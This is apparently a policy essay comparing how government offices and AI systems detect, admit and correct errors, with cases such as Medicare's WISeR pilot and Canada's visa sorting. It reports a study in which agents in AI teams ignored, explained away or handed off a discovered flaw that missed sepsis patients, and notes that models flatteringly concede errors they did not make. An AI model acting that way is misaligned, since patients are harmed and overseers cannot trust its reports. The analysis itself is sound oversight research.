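Government agencies increasingly buy teams of AI agents that each handle one part of a case. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams attend to the overall result as well as a single agent does. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

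The researchers set goals that could not all be met, so the agents had to decide how much to prioritise safety over cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each, for a total of at least $108,000. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of one manager and eight programmers than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two slightly older models and 5 points or less with two others.

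The transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Averaged over the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team, but the gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it.

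These failures closely match the steps of error recognition. They also resemble what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone in an office assumes that a colleague is responsible. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Together, these changes raised the team's score by 32 points.

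The size of the gap was unpredictable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the behaviour in the transcripts explained less of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and used a language model to classify the agents' behaviour. An agency's own agents may behave differently, but the agency still can't assume that a model that is careful alone will be careful in a team.

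### Motives to hide an error

Those who think governments are worse than AI systems at recognising errors usually start by arguing that agencies have reasons not to report them. An official who reports a fault may embarrass her minister or lose her office its budget. These risks don't apply to a model, and the agency can examine it in ways that no official would tolerate. The Dutch benefits office, for example, could have run every application through its risk model twice, changing only the applicant's nationality. The difference between the scores would have revealed the discrimination. An official given the same file twice would remember it, and would probably be more careful if she knew that someone was comparing her answers.

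A model can be tested for errors, which is a strong argument in its favour, provided that someone runs the tests and knows the right answers. The argument is weaker when it comes to admitting errors. A language model will readily concede a mistake, but it may also concede one it didn't make, because developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people like to hear that they are right.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this with the court of the Second Emperor of Qin, where the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer, called it a horse, and later punished the officials who had said it was a deer. Training that rewards agreement can have a similar effect on a model, even without fear of punishment. If an official asks the model "Are you sure?", its reply may reflect how doubtful she sounded rather than whether its answer was correct.

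The admission of error that matters to a claimant has to come from the agency, which still has a budget and reputation to protect after it buys the software. Niu argues that digital administration can make errors less visible to the public, because the agency absorbs them internally. In data for ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, a 0.1 rise in a country's online public services score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that a public database recorded any AI failure there the next year.

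This evidence is weak because the sample is small, the estimate is imprecise, and the database depends on press reports and covers companies as well as governments. Better administration might also have prevented some failures.

A new instruction can correct a model quickly, but retraining a large model is expensive, so developers do it only at intervals. Either change can also make correct answers wrong, so the agency has to repeat its tests. Changing the model also does not compensate people who were wrongly refused before the change.

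### Complaints and consequences

The opposite argument is that AI systems are worse at recognising their errors because nothing happens to them when they are wrong. A model doesn't meet the people it refuses, worry about their cases or face questions from a judge. Unless the agency supplies the results of appeals, it also has no information about which of its decisions were overturned.

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that institutions stay reliable through self-correcting mechanisms, or ways of finding and exposing their own mistakes. Science has strong ones, since a researcher can make a career by proving an established theory wrong. Democracies have elections, courts and a free press. Harari thinks that developers should train algorithms to signal uncertainty about their own outputs, but that this will not be enough and people will still need institutions that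 can catch errors unlike any that humans make.

This is a good case against relying on a system to check itself. However, it compares a model on its own with a whole government, including courts and newspapers that can also examine decisions made by AI. If an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people, they can sue whether an official or a computer refused them.

Fear of blame can make an official check a file twice, but it can also make her hide a mistake she finds. A model faces no consequences for its errors, so it has neither reaction. The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* looked for harm more often once the researchers made one of them responsible for doing so, without any threat of punishment. Clear instructions can therefore replace some of the effect that consequences have on people.

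Complaints are harder to replace, because they can reveal a kind of error that nobody has thought of. A model can read far more complaints than an official can, but it may miss the unusual ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a warning from the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who found that automated analysis of public comments was good at grouping common views but weak at picking out rare and unexpected ones.

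Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 complaints. Of these, 9,990 are about delays, and the other ten are from people who report that their payments fell after they changed their surname. An AI summary headed "Most claimants are unhappy with waiting times" would be accurate but would leave out the only complaints that point to a fault in the program. An overworked official could miss them too, but one who notices two such letters may look for more.

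An AI system without access to complaints and appeals is probably worse than a reasonably attentive office at detecting new kinds of error. The difference is smaller where officials don't learn the outcome either, as in asylum cases. The argument about correction is sound but limited, since a model can't reopen a case or pay compensation on its own authority, but most officials can't either.

### What forms and models both leave out

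Danzig (2022) argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that AI systems resemble bureaucracies and markets. People invented all three to handle more information than a single mind can. Each reduces reality to narrow inputs, such as the bits in a computer, the entries on a form or the prices in a market, and then looks for patterns in them. None of them understands the circumstances that shaped or distorted those inputs. On this view, bureaucracies and markets already have the opacity and lack of common sense that people fear in AI.

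In "AI as Governance", an article republished in *Markets, Bureaucracy, Democracy, ... AI?* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell describes markets, bureaucracies and democracies as systems that turn a society too complex for anyone to grasp into simpler representations that people can act on. All of these representations lose information. A price leaves out why a good is scarce, and a benefit category leaves out most of a claimant's life. Language models may become another such system, one that summarises a vast body of written culture and loses information in its own way.

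The most convincing argument about detection is that neither an office nor a model can notice an error that depends on a fact it never received. If a form has no question about bad days, an official and a model working only from that form will both misjudge a woman whose arthritis varies from day to day.

A government office and a language model can miss different information. The model can take account of a five-page letter that a clerk would reduce to a code, while the clerk can telephone the claimant's daughter to learn more. For any particular decision, asking what each would leave out is more useful than asking which is worse in general.

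The comparison between AI systems and bureaucracies is much weaker when it comes to admitting errors, because bureaucracies have interests of their own and Danzig's point about narrow inputs doesn't explain why Australian officials withheld legal advice. It is more useful for correcting errors. Danzig notes that societies learned to control bureaucracies and markets through auditors, inspectors and judges, usually after something had gone wrong. He recommends supervising an AI system like a junior official, with probation, regular reassessment, and wider duties only if it performs well. But the controls on bureaucracies took centuries to develop, and Danzig expects there to be less time to develop them for AI.

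### When a government and its AI share assumptions

A government and an AI system might each recognise some errors and still do worse together. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) makes this argument about authoritarian states. A ruler who allows no free press or real elections has trouble finding out what is going wrong, and AI seems to offer a way of knowing what people think without letting them say it. But the ruler's beliefs influence which data the state collects, what the system looks for and how officials read the results. A system trained on past arrests to identify dissidents will point to the groups that the police already distrusted, and new arrests will then appear to confirm the suspicion.

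Harari argued in 2018 that AI favours tyranny because it helps rulers gather data in one place. Farrell and colleagues reply that the same concentration can mislead those rulers. "AI as Governance" cites supporting research by E. Yang, which found that China's surveillance systems were poor at predicting political trouble without data from other sources, because people hide their opinions when they know the state is watching.

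The same loop can arise in a democratic benefits office, even if every record is accurate. Suppose 1% of claims are fraudulent in both the north and the south of a city, but managers believe the north is worse. They investigate 900 claims in the north and 100 in the south, and find nine frauds in the north and one in the south. A model trained on these fraud counts but not the number of investigations would rate the north as nine times as risky. Managers would see their suspicion confirmed by an apparently unbiased system, and might send even more investigators north.

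Farrell and colleagues think that democracies have a better chance of escaping self-deception because people there can protest, sue or vote. That is plausible, though the Dutch parents wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud needed years to get the mistake recognised. Most of the evidence in *Spirals of Delusion* concerns older uses of statistics. For example, Chinese officials met poverty targets by moving villagers into urban flats. This evidence shows that governments deceive themselves with numbers, but it does not yet show how much AI adds to the problem.

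AI could also weaken the ways governments learn of their mistakes. Niu recalls the palace officials of Tang China, who began as messengers and gained power by deciding which reports the emperor saw first. A model that ranks and summarises complaints for a minister would similarly affect what the minister sees, although it does not seek power. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues add in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that opaque systems, large numbers of decisions and limited access to records can together overwhelm oversight bodies.

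When a government agency relies on an AI system, errors are likely to be hardest to detect where the system's output replaces other sources of information. They can also be harder to admit, since the agency can blame the supplier and the supplier can blame the agency's data. The effect on correction is less direct, because it arises when the figures suggest there is no fault to correct.

None of this is inevitable, because a model's output can also contradict an agency's decision. The software that checks draft disability decisions at the US Social Security Administration finds mistakes that judges have missed, and judges can find mistakes in its warnings. A government and an AI system are worse at recognising errors together when they share data and assumptions, but can be better at it when they use different ones.

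### Planting errors to compare the two

These arguments depend on how particular offices and systems behave, so a general answer would need measurements. One fair test would be to plant known errors in matched caseloads and count how many the government offices and the AI systems each find, admit and correct.

The test should compare whole arrangements, such as an office with its supervisors and appeals against the same office with an AI system and its checks. Comparing an official with a bare model would leave out most of the ways in which either gets corrected. An agency could run the test as follows:

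1. Take a large set of closed cases, remove the names, and have independent experts establish the right decision in each.
2. Plant errors of several kinds, including misread documents, false records, an instruction that conflicts with the law, and a target that rewards the wrong outcome.
3. Assign the cases at random to the two arrangements, without telling staff or developers which ones contain errors.
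4. Record separately whether anyone detects each error, whether the agency acknowledges it in writing, and whether it finds and corrects all the other cases affected.

Writing a correct answer key is difficult, even for experts. Experts wrote the key for Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very difficult questions for AI. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions it closely reviewed had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. If a test of benefits decisions had similar errors in its key, it would penalise whichever side, AI or government, answered those questions correctly.

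Separate results for detection, acknowledgement and correction matter because most errors can be detected and still not be corrected. Suppose the office detects 60% of the planted errors, acknowledges half of those and corrects 80% of the ones it acknowledges. It then corrects 24% of all the planted errors. If the arrangement with AI detects 75%, but managers acknowledge only 30% of those and correct 90% of the ones they acknowledge, about 20% are corrected.

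The test also has to include enough errors. If each side receives 100 separate errors and one detects 60 and the other 75, the difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points. With 400 errors each, the margin falls to about 6 points. But 400 cases affected by a single unlawful instruction count as only one error, because whoever notices the instruction has found them all. To compare the two sides on faulty rules, the agency would need to test them on many different ones.

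Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If a team finds 80 of 100 planted errors and 240 real ones, it has probably found about 80% of the real ones too, which implies 300 in total and 60 still to be found. This estimate of the remaining errors is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. They often will be, because people can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of.

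Nobody appears to have compared how well a government office and an AI system recognise their own mistakes. "AI as Governance" notes that there is "remarkably little research" that systematically compares bureaucratic decisions with algorithmic ones. Existing work covers only parts of this comparison. Tsui planted errors in models' answers, Posner and Saran gave models and judges the same cases, and federal reviewers re-examine states' food-assistance files.

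An agency could start by testing only how well errors are detected, using a few hundred closed files and the staff who already check its decisions. It is harder to test whether managers admit errors, because those who know that an error is only an exercise lose nothing by admitting it.

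## Using officials to review the system's decisions

Most agencies that let AI prepare decisions have an official review them before they go out. How many mistakes the official catches depends largely on her working conditions.

A system might misread the page of the veteran's service record that shows two years of work beside a runway, and draft a refusal of the hearing-loss claim because it found no sign of loud noise at work. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs the record itself, since the system's summary leaves the runway out, and time to read it. She also needs the skill to decide the claim unaided, or she may not realise that the job code on the page means aircraft noise. Then she needs the authority to overrule the draft, and a manager who won't hold it against her. If agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes a page of reasons and lowers the number of claims she finishes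 that day, she will tend to agree when she is unsure.

These conditions can't make up for one another. An experienced reviewer with plenty of time will still miss the runway if she sees only the summary.

### How much error a review removes

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that officials catch, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is:

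e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The first term covers the errors officials miss, and the second covers the new ones they introduce. If *e* is 4%, *c* is 30% and *w* is 1%, the error rate after review is 2.8% + 0.96% = 3.76%, barely below the original 4%. In 100,000 decisions, officials correct 1,200 of the 4,000 errors but wrongly change 960 correct decisions, so there are only 240 fewer errors overall. At ten minutes per review, the agency spends about 69 hours of staff time for each error in that net reduction.

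A *w* of 1% does so much damage because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. Review lowers the error rate only if:

c ÷ w > (1 − e) ÷ e

With a 4% error rate, officials must be more than 24 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one for their review to reduce errors. If the supplier improves the system so that only 1% of its decisions are wrong, officials must be more than 99 times as likely. The officials in the example slightly reduce errors at the 4% rate, but they would raise a 1% error rate to about 1.7%.

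Review helps much more where errors are concentrated. If 20% of the system's proposed refusals are wrong, the same officials reduce the error rate to 14.8%. When officials review only refusals, they correct some wrongful refusals but also introduce some wrongful grants. An agency may welcome that exchange even if the total number of errors stays the same.

Agencies rarely know *c* or *w*, but they can easily count the share of decisions that officials overrule. That share is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*, or 2.16% in the first example. It also puts an upper limit on *c*. If a system gets 5% of decisions wrong and officials overrule it in 0.5% of cases, they catch at most a tenth of its errors.

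### Evidence on how well people review

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argued that most research shows people can't do what these policies expect of them.

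Some officials follow the system too readily, which lowers *c*. Police officers in London judged a facial-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Others overrule the system in the wrong cases, which raises *w*. American judges often detained defendants whom a risk tool recommended releasing, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

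Green also objected that requiring human review can make a faulty system look safe and let the agency and its supplier shift the blame to the official who signed off. Green proposed requiring an agency to justify the system in writing, with evidence that people can review it effectively, and then obtain public approval.

The criticism of the laws is persuasive, because a rule that only requires an official to be involved doesn't ensure that she catches the system's mistakes. There is less evidence for Green's alternative. Public approval might not lead to fewer errors, and officials who decide without AI don't have to prove their accuracy first.

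Reviewers have also done well in some cases. The child-welfare risk tool in Allegheny County sometimes showed staff a miscalculated score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones. They had heard the caller's account of the family, which the tool did not use.

Officials overrode Poland's system for profiling unemployed people far less often. From 2014, job centres asked each person 24 questions, and software used the answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. Officials could change the profile but did so in only about 0.6% of cases. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. If the software wrongly profiled 5% of people, officials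 caught at most 12% of its errors.

The low override rate would be harmless if the software was almost always right, but the rate doesn't show whether it was. It may also leave out cases where officials changed an answer on the form to get the profile they wanted. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished the system the next year.

Experiments can separate these explanations. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three from the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Those in the third were civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that gave them reason to doubt it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, so the researchers found no automation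 bias.

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently dominated Dutch news, had made these officials more alert to discrimination.

These results are good evidence that officials don't treat a prediction as more authoritative just because a computer made it. They are weaker evidence that officials will catch a computer's errors, because people can defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

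Three studies from 2025 bear more directly on whether reviewers catch errors:

- Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.
- Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases. Their average diagnostic score was 73%, compared with 85% for the others, although all of them had had training in using AI.
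- Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in which a judge saw a risk tool's advice in randomly chosen cases. The advice did not measurably improve the judge's bail decisions, but the tool alone and a language model alone both did worse than the judge.

The bail trial is evidence against the idea that people usually make decisions worse when they overrule algorithms. The other two studies suggest that knowing a system can be wrong doesn't help reviewers much unless they can tell when it is. In the hiring and lending experiment, reviewers would have had to compare many decisions to tell, because discrimination seldom shows in a single file.

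### Losing the skill to disagree

Officials who only review a system's drafts get less practice at deciding cases themselves. Green cites research from as early as 1983 on how automating part of a job can weaken people's skills and make the remaining work harder.

The best recent evidence on whether using AI weakens people's own skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, in examinations done without AI, they found one in 22.4%. The study compared two periods and did not assign AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

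Even a modest loss of skill can cancel out the benefit of review. In the first example, if *c* falls from 30% to 20% and nothing else changes, the error rate after review is 4.16%, which is higher than it would be without review.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images for an object missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the images, but 30% of the time when it appeared in only 1% of them. Reading a benefits file is a different task, but a reviewer who has agreed with the last 200 drafts may well read the next one less closely.

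An agency can slow the loss of skill by having officials regularly decide some claims from scratch. New staff need this most, since otherwise they may learn what a correct decision looks like from the system they are supposed to check.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026, the US government began using AI to help decide whether Medicare, its health insurance for older and disabled people, should cover certain treatments. Doctors in six states must now either get approval before giving treatments such as steroid injections in the spine or face a review before Medicare pays. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls the pilot the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model.

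CMS has good reason to check some of these treatments. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which cover chronic wounds, rose by nearly 700% in two years. But the checks also affect patients such as Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, who drove for ten hours over two trips to get an injection that used to take one trip (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

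A technology company handles the requests in each state. Software can approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the company earns a share of the money Medicare saves through refusals. It earns nothing from a refusal that a new request or an appeal overturns, and it must process repeat requests at its own expense. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that CMS audits the decisions and may remove a company that is often wrong.

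The audits matter a great deal because a company can profit from wrongful refusals. Suppose, to simplify, that it earns $300 for each refusal that stands. If it makes 900 correct refusals, it earns $270,000. If it also wrongly refuses 100 patients and 25 of them get the decision overturned, it earns $292,500. Records obtained through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, show that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10% (EFF, 2026). A 10% cut would leave the company with $263,250, less than it would have earned from the correct refusals alone, but a 5% cut would leave it with $277,875. In this example, the penalty deters wrongful refusals only if the audits find them and the cut is near the top of that range.

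This means that the clinician checks refusals for a company that loses income whenever she disagrees with one, but it does not show that a company has refused care to make money.

Approval rates differ widely between states. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. In Ohio, the company Innovaccer was approving about 80% of cases by August, according to slides in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). EFF's records show that Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Two companies together refused over 20,000 requests.

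The requests may have differed in the treatments they covered and the quality of their paperwork. Early figures can also mislead because, shortly before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Still, such large differences under one national programme are a reason to give several companies the same files and compare their answers.

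The Texas figures imply that 38 of every 100 requests did not pass at first, and that physicians then approved 22 of those 38, or 58%. This suggests that review there was more than a formality, though some approvals may have come after doctors sent missing documents. The figures don't show how many of the 16 remaining refusals were right. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) also warns that they cover a short period in one state.

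Some refusals suggest that nobody read the file carefully. Tahir reports that an Oklahoma radiologist wrote four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. An Arizona doctor asked for an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspected that AI had made up or garbled the facts. The head of Humata Health, the company assigned to Oklahoma, had not heard of any such errors.

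A clinician with the original records should have caught both mistakes, but the letters don't show whether software or a person made them. Jeb Shepard of Washington's state medical association said doctors in the state doubted that trained physicians were reviewing the refusals (Howie, 2026, *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*).

The evidence of delay is stronger. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request in EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. The University of Washington's hospitals told Howie that approvals that used to take one to three days now took 15 to 20 days. Senator Cantwell's office reported that Virtix let only the employee who submitted a request see its progress, so a request could stall when that person was away.

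CMS noticed many of these problems quickly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and questioned Virtix about blank letters and "denial patterns". Genzeon accepted full responsibility. Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. According to The Spokesman-Review, Virtix blamed an unexpectedly high number of requests.

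CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan for meeting the deadline. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) points out that this action concerned Virtix's speed, not the accuracy of its AI. Lateness is much easier to detect than a wrongful refusal, because a computer can count days without anyone reading a file.

Abe Sutton, who heads the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, said the pilot aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care, and that he expected approval rates to vary at first. A CMS spokesperson said clinicians oversee all the AI's decisions and that companies that perform poorly will face corrective action.

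Those replies don't show how well the review works. In June, the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot. EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy or bias, but it lists no test results among the records it has received. For outsiders to judge the review, CMS would need to publish how many refusals the software proposed, how many the clinicians reversed, and how often independent doctors agreed with the clinicians.

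### Canada's visa sorting

Canada's immigration department tries to limit automation bias in its handling of visitor-visa applications. Its software finds simple applications eligible and leaves the rest to officers. The department says that officers do not see the rules that sorted an application and that the software never recommends a refusal.

Withholding the system's risk assessment from the officer protects her independence. If she saw that an application was rated high-risk because of the applicant's travel history, she might look for problems there and give less weight to a letter from his employer. Without that information, she has to form her own view. Keeping the system's rules from thousands of staff also makes it harder for applicants to learn them and adjust their answers.

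But hiding the rules also hides their faults from the officers, who are best placed to notice them. If a rule wrongly sends 500 applicants from one region to the slower queue and 250 officers share the work, each officer sees about two of them and can't tell that the applicants have anything in common. An officer who can't see the rules can still tell that the software left the application to her.

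*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's official impact assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The assessment emphasised transparency and safeguards, but applicants still tried to work out the rules by comparing their cases. They also treated waiting as a harm in itself, which the assessment did not adequately address. People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants and their theories may be wrong, so their posts are better evidence that applicants were confused than that applications were sorted unfairly.

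The department also uses Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that shows officers a condensed version of each file. Immigration lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on it instead of the full application and sent generic refusals. The department says Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions, but an officer who doesn't know the sorting rules can still depend on what another program has selected.

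Keeping the rules secret from individual officers makes sense if someone else can see everything. A separate team with full access to the rules could compare refusals and waiting times across groups of applicants.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

When a review fails, everyone involved may be able to blame someone else. In WISeR, the clinician can say she relied on the software's summary, the company can say it applied Medicare's criteria, and CMS can say it required a clinician to review each refusal. When Think Global Health asked the companies about refusals, Humata and Cohere Health, the company for Texas, both referred it to CMS for the data. They may be right that only CMS has the figures for the whole pilot, but the Government Accountability Office concluded in May that CMS had effectively transferred authority over some payment decisions to the companies.

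Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears like this an "ethics sink". In their account, Weber's kind of bureaucracy depends on a bargain in which officials give up much of their freedom to act on their own convictions and, in return, carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. Their superiors answer for the rules, and elected politicians answer for the superiors. The bargain works because people respond to rewards and penalties. Software does not, so any responsibility passed to it is lost.

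Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks, where nobody is responsible for a decision, result from choices about how to design the technology and the institution. They disagree with people who think AI makes such sinks inevitable. An office's forms and procedures also shape its decisions, but nobody holds a form responsible for them, and Schmitz and Bryson think AI should have the same status. They set three conditions for using it: clear and just lines of human accountability, staff who can verify that the system works correctly, and no damage to the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its long-term care for public institutions. They add that believing AI to be unaccountable can make it so, because agencies may then buy systems that don't keep proper records.

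The argument is convincing about records and lines of accountability, which an agency can write into a contract. Verification is harder. The experiments with doctors and professionals suggest that staff often can't tell when a system is wrong, even if they are formally responsible for noticing.

Clear accountability can also be unjust, as Green feared, if it holds the least powerful person responsible. An official who has seven minutes per file should not take the blame for errors that take 40 minutes to find. The manager who set the workload should answer for those errors, and the supplier should answer for faults in its software. A named senior official should answer for the rule and for stopping the system if it fails.

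Schmitz and Bryson also describe a loss that accountability can't repair. Officials differ in their moral outlook, and some will question a bad instruction or report it. If one system prepares every decision, fewer people may be in a position to object.

### Arrangements with evidence behind them

Asking officials to decide before they see the system's answer has some experimental support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice. Together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, although participants liked them less. The experiment involved choices about food, so the effect on benefits officials may differ. Deciding first also saves no time compared with working without AI, so it suits serious cases better than routine ones such as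 parking permits.

The evidence for concentrating review on the riskiest cases is much stronger, though it comes from medicine. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI scored one group's mammograms for cancer risk. One radiologist read that group's low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, while two radiologists read every image in the comparison group. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the comparison group. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support, and false alarms hardly increased.

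The radiologists could interpret an image unaided, looked at the original and later learned from further tests whether they had been right. A benefits office that lacks those conditions should not expect the same gain, but it can still use its reviewers' time better. Suppose an official has seven and a half hours a day to review 60 drafts, 4% of which contain an error. If she skims them all and catches 15% of the errors, she finds about one every three days. If she instead reads 11 randomly chosen files properly and catches 80% of their errors, she finds about the same number. But if the system can pick out 11 files of which 15% contain an error, and she reads those just as carefully, she finds more than one a day.

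This depends on the system correctly predicting which of its drafts are likely to be wrong, and it leaves 49 drafts unreviewed. The office would still need random checks to find errors in the drafts that the system rated as likely to be right.

Some agencies, such as the US Social Security Administration, use software to check an official's draft decision. The official stays in practice because she decides first, but the effect of this arrangement on accuracy is still largely untested.

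Agencies can also plant errors in the reviewers' ordinary work. Airport security services add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage, which gives screeners more to find and measures how many they miss. A benefits office could likewise put a few faulty drafts in each official's queue and withdraw them before any letter goes out. If officials caught only three in ten, the office would know it needed to give them more time or better evidence, or stop relying on their review as a safeguard.

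## Finding errors by sampling and appeals, and stopping a faulty system

An official who reviews one draft at a time can miss a fault that only shows across many cases, and in full automation nobody reads the drafts at all. The agency therefore also has to test the system as a whole, which it can do in six steps:

1. Run the system beside the existing office before relying on it. Officials decide every case as usual, the system decides the same cases without its answers counting, and independent experts settle the disagreements.
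2. Once the system is live, draw a random sample of its decisions every month and have people decide those cases afresh, from the original evidence and without seeing the system's answer.
3. Take extra samples of groups that are too small for the main sample to cover properly.
4. Sort successful appeals by cause, and search for other cases with the same cause.
5. Have outside auditors compare the system with the law as well as with its own specification.
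6. Pause the system if the results cross a limit that the agency set before launch.

In the trial, the experts should also review some files on which the officials and the system agreed. Suppose the two disagree on 60 of 1,000 files, and the experts side with the officials on 35 and with the system on 25. The system made ten more errors than the officials on those 60 files. But nobody has checked the other 940, where both may have misread the law in the same way.

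The monthly samples should cover refusals as well as grants, as SNAP's reviews do, and also applications that people gave up on.

### How many files to check

A sample can miss an error because it contains no affected file, or because the checker opens an affected file and doesn't notice. Let *p* be the share of decisions with the error, *s* the chance that the check spots it in an affected file, and *n* the number of files. Each file has a probability of *ps* of revealing the error, so the chance that the sample reveals it at least once is:

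1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If 2% of decisions contain a particular kind of error and the check always detects it, a sample of 150 decisions has about a 95% chance of revealing it. If the check detects it only half the time, the chance falls to 78%, and the agency needs to sample 300 decisions to get back to 95%. If the checklist doesn't cover that kind of error, the check won't detect it however large the sample is.

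Even if a careful check of 150 files finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. If the checkers spot only half of the errors, the rate could be as high as about 4%.

The value of *s* depends on the kind of error. The same reviewer may catch nearly every wrong date but never notice that a letter is missing a paragraph. An agency can estimate *s* by planting errors in the cases reviewers check, as it can in officials' queues, but only for the kinds of error it has thought of.

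Random samples are also poor at finding errors that affect small groups. If a system gets 20% of decisions wrong for a group that makes up 1% of applicants, those errors affect only 0.2% of all decisions. A reviewer who checks 150 random files and misses nothing has a 26% chance of finding one of these errors. Checking 14 random files from that group would raise the chance to 96%.

Differences in results between groups can suggest which groups to sample. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of Medicare patients, insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, and 11% of requests from everyone else. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report on 19 insurers by the Office of Inspector General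 at the US Department of Health and Human Services. The gap may have medical reasons, so it doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, but it is a good reason to check some of them.

A similar comparison could have drawn attention to Australia's unlawful cancellation of income support for unemployed people. First Nations people made up 16% of those using the government's employment service but 46% of those who lost their payments, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

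### The missing question on VA's checklist

VA pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died because of their service. Since about 2020, software has read the death certificate and the application and applied fixed rules. If a claim meets all of them, the software grants it and writes the letter. Claims it can't grant go to staff, so this is one-sided delegation.

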